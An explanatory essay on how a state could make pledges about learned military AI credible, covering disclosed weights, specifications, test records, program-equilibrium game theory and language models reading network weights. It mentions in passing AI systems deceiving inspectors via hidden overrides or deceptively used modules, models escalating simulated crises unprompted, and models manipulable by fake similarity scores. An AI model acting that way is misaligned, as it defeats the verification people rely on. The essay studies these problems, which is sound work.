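# What a state discloses when it discloses a learned military policy: weights, specifications, test records and proof of identity

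## What is a learned military policy, and what could a state disclose about it?

A military machine that acts or advises by itself follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Engineers wrote the earliest policies by hand. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radar transmitters, behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. Many newer systems run a learned policy, which comes from training a neural network on examples or simulated practice. A state that wants a neighbour to believe a promise about a hand-written system can point to the line of code that implements it, but a learned policy has no such line. The state can instead disclose the network itself, a written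 description of how the system should behave, or a log of what it did in tests, and it can try to prove that the system in the field is the one it has shown.

In an invented case, State A and State B dispute a stretch of sea. A patrols it with armed drones that run a learned policy, and pledges to B that the drones fire only if fired upon. Ten times a second, each drone takes in a camera image, a radar picture and microphone sound, and chooses whether to hold course, follow a vessel, withdraw or fire. When a drone approaches one of B's ships, a captain who believes the pledge can let it come, but a captain who doubts it may think it safest to shoot the drone down early. Under A's pledge, the other drones would then be free to fire.

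### From observations to an action

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The first list comes from the drone's sensors and includes values such as the brightness of each pixel and the strength of each radar return. The network passes this list through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a further number of its own. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives 0.9 for the brightness of a flash, 0.4 for a vessel's closing speed and 0.7 for its distance, with weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 and an added number of −0.6. The total is 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.7, which the unit passes to the next layer. If the flash were only 0.1, the total would be −0.9 and the unit would pass on zero. Real inputs seldom correspond to things as easily named as a flash. A network can have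 anywhere from thousands of weights to, in a large language model, hundreds of billions or more.

The last layer produces one score for each possible action. The drone may take the action with the highest score, but often the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one action at random. The usual formula gives each action a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering T makes the highest-scoring action more likely.

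Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers. In reinforcement learning, the method most relevant to a drone, engineers write a scoring rule: perhaps one point for every minute the drone keeps an intruder in view, and minus a hundred whenever it fires on a vessel that has not fired. A program then runs the drone through simulated patrols and works out, for every weight, how the expected score would change if that weight were slightly larger. It adjusts each one by a small step:

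new weight = old weight + step size × slope

The slope is the rate at which the expected score rises with that weight. Millions of such steps produce a network that scores well. A language model gets most of its weights in a similar way, by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Further training then favours the kinds of answer its developer wants.

The penalty for unprovoked fire is part of the training program, which stays in the laboratory. The drone carries the resulting list of weights, and many different lists would have earned the same score. Suppose every hostile shot in the simulator came with both a flash and a bang. One network might respond only to the two together and another to the flash alone, and both would score the same. The second might mistake sunlight on a wheelhouse window for gunfire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this kind of weakness brittleness,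 meaning that performance drops, often quickly, in conditions outside the training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. One of their examples is an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. This example is uncomfortably close to the case of A's drones, and it also raises a problem of definition, because two honest admirals could disagree about whether a shot across the bow counts as being fired upon.

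### The decision procedure

The weights do not settle the action by themselves. The whole process, which can go by the name of the decision procedure, has this form:

action = f(weights, observations, configuration, random draw)

Here *f* is the computation defined by the network's layers, the connections within it, and the way the rest of the software uses its output. The weights are the numbers set during training. The observations are everything the network receives from outside, including earlier moments of the same flight if the network has memory. The random draw is the number that determines which action is chosen when the software samples instead of taking the action with the top score.

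Configuration covers everything else that affects the action. For a language model, it includes the written instructions the operator places before each request. Changing these can make a model with the same weights give bold advice instead of cautious advice. Configuration also includes any software that can block or override the network's choice, and the numerical precision of the chip, since rounding can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

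Changing the temperature can greatly change how often a drone fires, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose that in a tense but peaceful encounter the drone's network gives holding course a score of 3 and firing a score of 1, with the other actions scoring too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the drone fires with a probability of about 12 percent each time it chooses an action. At 0.25, the probability is about one in 3,000. If the software always takes the top score, the drone never fires in that situation. A drone that chooses ten times a second makes 3,000 choices in five minutes, so even at 0.25 it would fire about once on average in that time if the situation didn't change.

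### Learned systems in trial and in use

The best-documented learned pilots are American. The research agency DARPA first held a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a Lockheed Martin entry took second place and beat an Air Force F-16 weapons instructor. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes how that entry was built. One network used the state of the fight to select which of three separately trained policies should fly the aircraft at each moment. The engineers named these policies "control zone", "conservative shooter" and "aggressive shooter". Against a range of opponents, the combination did significantly better than any of the three alone. The names describe what the engineers intended, but the weights determine how conservatively the "conservative shooter" acts in a fight unlike its training.

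In a video reported by DefenseScoop (2024), the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said that machine-learning agents controlled the flight path of a real fighter for the first time in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one team needed no more than six months to train a new type of network to the point of live flight. The programme went on to dogfights against crewed F-16s, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, describes the AI as "non-deterministic", which in the terms above means that the random draw matters. It also reports that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed over 21 flights. This software is part of the configuration,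 and someone who held only the network's weights would not have seen those changes.

By late 2026 the work had moved on to real sensors and ordinary aircraft. In April the X-62 carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, with AI agents steering by live infrared data (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Kohler, writing for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes parallel tests of safety rules that keep an autonomous vehicle inside limits its users have set. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who can take over by flipping a switch. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range are now routine and combat beyond visual range comes next. The Air Force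 has received more than 30 proposals for tests in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years for the X-62 alone, where it had planned for three, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). DARPA's programme manager still speaks of "many hard questions" about how far to trust combat AI.

These are test aircraft, but the language-model case comes from a war. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges intelligence for American commanders and speeds up their choice of targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) puts its users at over 100,000, twice the number in January. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Capital Brief, Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven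 during the campaign, and the system supplied targeting and target priorities in real time. Maven's output is advice, and a person must act on it before a strike. But the campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, and former officials suggest that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Maven also shows how quickly the weights behind a familiar name can change. In March 2026, after a dispute over how the military may use Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and was bringing in frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent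 (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven's use kept growing, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining staff takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A rival that had studied Maven's language model in February would have learned little about its successor.

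Other states are building such systems too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Lancet, an attack drone that Russia has used widely in Ukraine and that reportedly chooses targets with AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek language model to generate military simulations.

### What State A could show State B

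A could give B the drones' weights and the architecture that specifies how they are used. B would then have the part of the decision procedure that training produced, in the same numbers that run on the drone. But B could not tell by reading several million numbers, as it could by reading a treaty, whether they contain a rule such as "fire only if fired upon".

A could instead publish a specification, a written statement of how the drones are meant to behave. B's lawyers and admirals could read it, argue about warning shots and ask for better wording. But the drones do not consult the specification in flight. It describes the behaviour A's engineers were aiming for when they designed the training, and how closely the drones match it depends on the weights.

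A test record logs the situations in which A has tested the drones and what they did in each, so it describes their actual behavior. The Air Force's figure of 27 intercepts is a small part of such a record, but B would also want to know how each encounter began, which software version the drone was running, and which runs ended badly. Even a complete record covers only past tests. Twenty sensor readings with ten levels each allow 10^20 combinations, so ten million tests would cover one in ten trillion. B would have to infer how the drones would behave in the rest from similar cases, and a brittle system can behave differently in similar cases.

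None of this helps B if the drones over the disputed water run different weights. B therefore also needs an identity proof, which is evidence that the weights in use are the ones A disclosed or tested. Engineers check this by comparing short fingerprints of the files, called hashes. An identity proof lets B apply what it has learned about those weights to the drone its captain faces, but adds no information about how the drone behaves.

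### Why disclose anything

States guard military software closely, so A needs a reason to disclose any of it. Patell and Guest (2026) offer one in *Demonstrating Restraint*, drawing on the study of international relations. They define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and consider it credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it overwhelming power and who might start a preventive war before it does. That fear can lead to war even if such power turns out to be impossible, so reassurance benefits the state that gives it. A is in the same position on a smaller scale, since it could lose a patrol drone, and possibly much more, to a nervous captain on B's side.

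A state achieves little by saying "trust us", because a state that means to cheat can say it just as easily. Theorists call this cheap talk and look for signals that make the sender give up or risk something. Patell and Guest find that spending money up front does not solve the problem in their setting, since an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone and would pay as well. Penalties that apply only if the state breaks its word are more promising, such as damage to its reputation or the loss of assets held in escrow, but they must outweigh the gain from cheating. Hardly any penalty is large enough when the gain is world dominance, though public embarrassment might be enough when it is a patrol boat, provided that others can tell a broken promise from an accident. Disclosure helps them do so, because once A has set out what its drones should do and shown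 what they run, it will find it harder to pass off a first shot as a malfunction.

Patell and Guest also consider a stronger device, the foreclosure guarantee, which makes it difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise later. Applied to AI, the guarantee can cover what a system is able to do (its capabilities) or what it will refuse to do even when its operator asks (its propensities). A's drones carry weapons, so A can only make a pledge about their propensities, which is harder to establish. Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival must also believe both that the systems it knows about have the promised propensity and that there are no others. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo much of the training that makes it refuse, so the state may have to show that nobody has altered the model since. A new government in A can also retrain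 the drones.

The project could still succeed because B need not be certain. Rivals start out unsure of each other's intentions, and Patell and Guest argue that a modest rise in confidence may be enough to keep them from attacking. Game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts, but nobody can yet read a large neural network in that way.

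In a June 2026 position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz state that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. They contrast this with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar from outside, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Weights and code give off no comparable signal, according to Help Net Security's account of the paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

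The claim is a judgement about the state of a field, and the evidence for it is mostly about language models: they escalated simulated crises without being instructed to, and attempts to explain networks from the inside are still immature. A drone's control network can be thousands of times smaller, so some questions that can't be answered for a language model may be answerable for a drone. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because inspectors used the neutron detector to identify a missile, and no treaty ever required an instrument to predict whether Moscow would launch it. An identity proof would do for A's drones roughly what the detector did for the SS-20, but B's captain needs to know what the drone will do.

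## What must a rival be able to do with a disclosed procedure before it can rely on it?

In what game theorists call a program game, players submit programs that can read each other and that choose the moves. The idea goes back to the 1980s, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* gave it its standard form in 2004. Researchers have since found several ways for such programs to rely on each other, which require very different kinds of access. Some programs only compare the two files, while some must prove theorems about the other program, run it, or learn how similar it is to them.

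Suppose A's drones meet an automated defence system on one of B's ships. Each side's machine must either hold fire or shoot before it can detect what the other does. The table gives each state's points, with A's first.

| | B holds fire | B shoots |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A shoots | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs make the encounter a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shooting is better for B whatever A does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and the same is true for A. So both shoot and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held fire. Theorists call holding fire "cooperating" and shooting "defecting". A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own choice, and mutual defection is the only one here. States that would rather both hold fire than carry out a successful ambush face an easier game, so the dilemma is a severe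 test of what disclosure can do.

### Comparing two files

Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, both cooperate and each state gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

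A clerk who can't read code could compare the two programs, one character at a time. The equilibrium holds because each state knows what its own program does and has learned that the other's is the same. A state can easily know what a one-line program does. But if the programs were identical neural networks, A would learn only that B's would act as its own would in the same situation, and A may not know how its own would act.

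The comparison is also fragile because it ignores meaning. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that changing a comment is enough to make the two programs defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Caspar Oesterheld gave other examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, including an extra space and a program that states the same rule in a different order, defecting if the two texts differ and otherwise cooperating. Two peaceful states that wrote their programs separately would shoot at each other if one program had an extra space. The problem is even worse for learned policies, because training starts from random numbers and two separate runs would almost never end with the same weights.

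Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can make any outcome an equilibrium if the players' strategies can produce it and it gives each player at least its floor, meaning the payoff below which the others cannot push that player. The programs play the agreed parts when all the texts match and punish any player whose text differs. The floor in this game is 1, so the theorem covers lopsided agreements too. If A always holds fire and B does so only 40 percent of the time, A averages 1.2 points and B 4.2, and A would still lose by breaking away. Disclosure can therefore hold a weak state to a bad bargain as well as make a fair one possible. Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about results like Tennenholtz's.

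### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of the programs' text with a proof. Their program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. An extra space no longer matters, because the proof concerns what the other program does.

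When two such programs meet, both cooperate, although the search looks circular. A's program must prove that B's will cooperate, which depends on whether B's program can prove that A's will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen. Around 95 percent expected both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect.

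The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Take a formal system for proving things and a statement P. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Now let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The condition follows from the code, because both programs would find a short enough proof of P if there were one, and finding it would make them cooperate. The argument behind the theorem, applied to this case, has four steps:

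1. Write a sentence, Ψ, that reads: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining that fact with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs are searching for such a proof and cooperate on finding it. So if Ψ has a proof, both cooperate. But that is just what Ψ asserts, so this reasoning has proved Ψ.
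4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by Ψ both programs cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever for a proof. Critch's 2016 paper proves a version of the theorem for programs that stop at a maximum proof length. The two programs still cooperate if their maximums are large enough, even if the maximums differ.

A state that fielded such a program could not be tricked, because the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. But it cooperates only when it can verify that the opponent will too. Critch and colleagues note that an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse gets no cooperation, however it would have behaved. If A's drones ran on such code, B's proof-searching defence would shoot them down even if they were entirely peaceful. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a large neural network as an example of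 a program about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful.

The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, they defect against each other, by the same four steps with "defect" in place of "cooperate". This happens even though their rule sounds friendlier than one that requires proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that two rival institutions may be at peace only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of an attack, so opening their procedures could bring on a conflict. They suggest that institutions first adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know they will" and only then reveal how they work.

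We can only guess how far this applies to navies and ministries, as Critch and colleagues partly concede. Their theorems apply to reasoners that can express computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations along with the resources needed to produce them. They argue that any general reasoner could acquire these abilities, and conjecture that a simpler version of the proof might apply to human institutions. Even for software, the time a naive proof search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In 2022 they left open the problem of getting two such programs to run, finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

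### Running the other program

A program that cannot prove anything about its opponent can still run the opponent's code. The obvious rule is to copy whatever the opponent does in that run. If only B's program uses this rule, it can run A's and respond. If both programs use it, A's starts by running B's, which starts by running A's, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards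 zero. With ε at 0.1, there are nine simulations on average, and the chance of going beyond 44 is under 1 percent. The innermost program cooperates, and each level above it copies that move, so the real move is also to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

A small ε makes the program slow, but a large one makes it easy to exploit. Suppose B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates blindly with probability ε, which gives B 5 points, and otherwise sees the defection and copies it, which gives B 1. On average B earns

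5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no more than the 3 points from cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

B could also cheat by chance. Its program might cooperate with probability q each time anyone runs it and defect otherwise. The simulation and the real encounter use separate random draws, so B's program may look peaceful in the one and shoot in the other. Now A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and working through the four possible outcomes gives B an average of

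1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

At q = 1, full cooperation, this equals 3, and its slope there is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the slope is negative and B gains by defecting occasionally. If ε is 1/3 or lower, no value of q earns B more than 3. With ε at 0.4, constant defection earns 2.6, but cooperating five times out of six earns about 3.02. The safe limit is therefore 1/3, though it depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, and the limit for both kinds of cheating is 2/3.

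For a learned policy, this is the most promising of the constructions so far, because a rival can run a program without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues stress that it works on programs that are hard to interpret. But the simulated run must be a fair sample of the real one. The program game guarantees this, since a program's only inputs are the other program's text and some random numbers. A drone also acts on sensor readings, so B would have to reproduce the encounter as well as the program.

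With a third state on the same coast, each program would have two others to run. If ε were 0.1, every simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so the number would grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Without shared randomness, the third state can cheat occasionally. A may detect the cheating in its simulation when B does not, and if only joint punishment would hurt the third state, it escapes. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation without shared randomness cannot support every agreement that file comparison can. Three states relying on simulation might therefore have to agree on a public source of random numbers as well as on access to each other's policies.

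A and B don't need to choose the same method. Oesterheld proved that the proof-searching program and the simulating program cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-searching program finds it and cooperates, and the simulating program copies that move. The simulating program therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem this means that a proof exists. With suitable settings, the result extends to PrudentBot, a stricter program by Barasz and colleagues. PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would retaliate against a constant defector, so it defects against programs that always cooperate. Of the programs Oesterheld studied, only the one that compares files fails to cooperate with the rest.

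### One number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) begins with three objections to disclosing the whole program. States and firms seldom allow such disclosure. It also permits many equilibria, some of them terrible for one side. Finally, a learned policy would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. The paper's alternative is to give each policy a single number measuring how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might infer it from a shared code base.

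In the paper's worked example, each policy is just a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The report equals the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which each player draws separately. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.8. A's policy now defects 40 percent of the time, but the gap of 0.2 also makes B's policy defect 20 percent of the time. With the paper's payoffs, where a lone defector gets 4, cheating lowers A's average payoff from 3 to 2.8.

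But if a lone defector's payoff is 5, A's average rises to 3.12 and the agreement breaks down. A measure that counted the gap at least double would restore it. So a similarity score can support a pledge only if a side that becomes slightly more aggressive changes the score enough to lose more than it gains.

The paper's main theorem is as general as Tennenholtz's. For any pair of strategies that gives each player at least its floor, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium. The measure used in the proof has only two values, 0 if the other player has submitted exactly the agreed policy and 1 otherwise. The players need to see only that number, but someone else has to examine the policies to compute it, with about as much access as the file-comparing program had.

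A second theorem offers some protection against lopsided agreements. If the measure meets certain conditions, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The theorem covers only games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, which excludes the dilemma used here because shooting gains 2 points against a peaceful opponent but only 1 against a hostile one.

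The researchers then tested whether learned policies could find such agreements by letting two policies take turns adjusting to each other. From random starting points, the policies generally ended in mutual defection, so ordinary training can evidently fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. When the researchers first trained each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against randomly generated policies, the same process led to partial cooperation.

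Language models react to similarity scores without special preparation, though unevenly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their opponents in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

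Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples per setting, so the percentages are rough. But they found that the choice of test behind the score hardly affected the results, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A state that could choose the number shown to such a model might get the model to cooperate without resembling it at all.

### When the strategy is a list of weights

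Most of these programs look nothing like the output of training. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, come closer with a game in which each player's strategy is a list of numerical parameters, as a network's weights are, and each player's behaviour depends on both lists. In the simplest version each player picks one number, θ, between −5 and 5. It then cooperates with probability

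σ(own θ + γ × other's θ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving one half. The coupling, γ, measures how strongly a policy responds to its opponent's number compared with its own. At γ = 0 each policy ignores the other.

Each player improves its own payoff in small steps, as in ordinary training. Suppose both start at 0, so that each cooperates half the time, and A considers raising its number a little. This makes A slightly more likely to cooperate and raises B's likelihood by γ times as much. When A cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 2 points if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, or 1.5 on average. When B cooperates instead of defecting, A gains 3 points if A cooperates and 4 if A defects, or 3.5 on average. A therefore gains by raising its number if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, so γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. In the stag hunt example, where mutual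 cooperation is worth more than a successful betrayal, the threshold is zero.

Todorov and colleagues also let a small neural network shape the response. The same threshold then applies to the ratio between how much a policy's probability of cooperating changes with the opponent's parameter and how much it changes with the policy's own.

The threshold determines only the initial direction of learning. At γ = 0.7, both players learn to cooperate and their numbers drift towards 5, but the result is not an equilibrium. If A then lowers its number to −5, its policy cooperates 18 percent of the time while B's still cooperates 82 percent of the time, and A earns about 3.9 instead of 3. At γ = 1.5, no such change raises a player's payoff. When Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the coupling, starting from zero, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate, much as in the similarity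 experiment.

The model assumes that each policy has complete access to its opponent's parameters and, at least in the fixed versions, is designed to respond to them. In the simplest version, a higher parameter is also known to mean more cooperation, whichever player it belongs to. The weights of A's drones have no such known meaning. To respond in the right direction, B's policy would have to recognise which changes among millions of weights make the drones more aggressive. Todorov and colleagues leave partial or noisy access for future work, along with certificates that a policy has some property, which could replace full disclosure of its parameters.

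### Will learned systems ever be transparent enough?

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that AI systems will be able to read each other. Progress has come from training larger systems on richer tasks, not from the compact, elegant, machine-readable designs that early writers on AI safety often imagined. These systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Two separately trained systems could even understand each other less well than two people do, since people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups.

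She considers several replies to her own objection. One is that advanced systems might later rebuild themselves in a more readable form so that others would trust and deal with them. But a system could have arranged something in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection. For example, A's drones might have nothing wrong with them, yet a station on shore could override them. Another is that engineers might build systems from modules small enough to examine one by one, though a system could still use trustworthy modules deceptively.

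Leskelä also suggests an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that the rivals would build together to examine each of them. It would be expensive, and its extra power might not be enough. She points to a worm with only 302 neurons, whose behaviour scientists still largely cannot explain from its wiring. A reader of her post questioned the comparison, arguing that researchers have the equivalent of the worm's architecture but perhaps not its weights, so their failure to simulate it proves little about a network they could actually run.

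Leskelä also considers building the promise into a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to understand. A might fit each drone with a lock that disables the gun until a sensor on the hull registers a hit, and B could then study the lock instead of the network. She warns that such mechanisms are rigid and can implement few of the commitments that states would want. Her example is automated nuclear retaliation, where unforeseen details such as odd weather have led to near-launches. The lock would also change A's pledge, because a drone could no longer return fire after a shot that missed.

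The objection most damages the method that relies on proof. File comparison never needed transparency, and with a similarity score, whoever computes the score has to deal with the problem. Another reader of Leskelä's post pointed out that simulation also avoids much of the problem, because two networks that can't interpret each other could still run each other in invented situations, such as one that offers a chance to betray.

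An offer from A to disclose its drones' decision procedure could therefore mean four different things. A might let B check a file against its own, give B something it can prove theorems about, let B run the policy, or have a third party report how closely the two sides' policies agree. B could get one of these without getting another. If A let B's engineers run the policy on a guarded computer, they could watch what it does in any encounter they managed to reproduce, but they would have no text to prove anything about. B could run the policy at home if A handed over every weight, but might still be unable to prove that the policy never fires first.

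## Can a network's behaviour be read from its weights?

If A hands over every weight and B's engineers only look at them, the engineers will learn almost nothing about how the drones will behave, because a list of several million numbers looks much the same whether the drones are peaceful or not. But language models can sometimes tell what a small network does from its weights, contrary to the usual view that this is impossible. In November 2026, several research groups printed the weights of small networks as text, gave them to language models and asked what the networks did. The answers were right far more often than guessing would explain.

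It matters what they were right about. From A's weights, B might be able to name the task the drones learned, such as patrolling a strait. It might predict what a drone will do in one particular situation, say when a grey patrol boat closes to 300 metres with its gun covered. Or it might rule out an action across a whole class of situations. Only ruling out supports A's pledge, which in the notation used earlier comes to this:

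for every series of observations in which nobody has fired on the drone, and for every random draw, f(weights, observations, configuration, random draw) ≠ fire

A correct name does not establish that, and neither do a thousand correct predictions, since the pledge also covers the situations nobody asked about.

### Naming the task

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) started this line of work with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They trained four networks to play simplified versions of the arcade games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid, printed the 17,253 weights of each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network played. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run the network or use a calculator, and it got no list of candidates. It named all four games correctly, Breakout with 99 percent confidence. Smaller models can sometimes do the same. Willison (2026),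 in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, tried three of the prompts on an open model running on a laptop. The model got all three right, taking about an hour on each.

Much of what can be read from the weights is in the first layer. The networks' inputs were labelled maps of the grid, such as one for the agent and one for moving objects, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. During training, the slope for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so if nothing ever appears on a square, the slope is zero and the weight keeps its small random starting value. Large weights therefore show where objects appeared. In Breakout, the large weights for the agent are along the bottom row, where the player's paddle moves. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned the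 weights into a heatmap with three lines of code and thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games from it.

The result also rested on only four correct answers, so Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, classes it as weaker evidence. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested it more carefully with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu fixed the grading rules before the first question, asked about each network five times, and included untrained networks to check whether the model would wrongly assign them a purpose. The new networks had 13,586 weights and played Atari games by reading the console's memory, which is 128 bytes with no spatial layout, so there was no map to look at.

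Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway every time, Breakout four times out of five and Ms. Pac-Man never. It recognised Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, from the strong bias towards "up". For Pong and Breakout, it picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to published maps of Atari memory that it remembered. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but no map it remembered matched them. Kundu counts finding the bytes as weight reading and naming them as recall, which seems fair.

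Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained, so it was not just guessing. But on other questions its answers followed its prior expectations. Kundu showed it the middle layers of three small language models that had learned Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and it answered "English" in all 15 runs. Asked what small image generators drew, it described handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs, when the true answers were circles, squares and triangles. Kundu disguised the networks for a set of control tasks by padding them with unused inputs and outputs, which accidentally gave them the shape of a well-known lunar-landing benchmark. Claude then answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs, and explained away contrary evidence that it had noticed.

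Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, argues that an LLM's skill at reading weights is mostly local arithmetic plus recognition of familiar datasets. The networks tested classify images and have about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset in which outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the rest for animals. Claude Opus 5.5 identified it with 90 percent confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network just as accurate. Claude still grouped those four outputs together but named them according to the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In another test, it misidentified a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

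Most of Ahmed's tests are single runs with one model, but the pattern is still a problem for B. No public benchmark looks like a classified patrol policy, so a reader that fills gaps with the nearest familiar thing would describe an ordinary patrol drone. That description would add little, because A has already told B what its drones are for.

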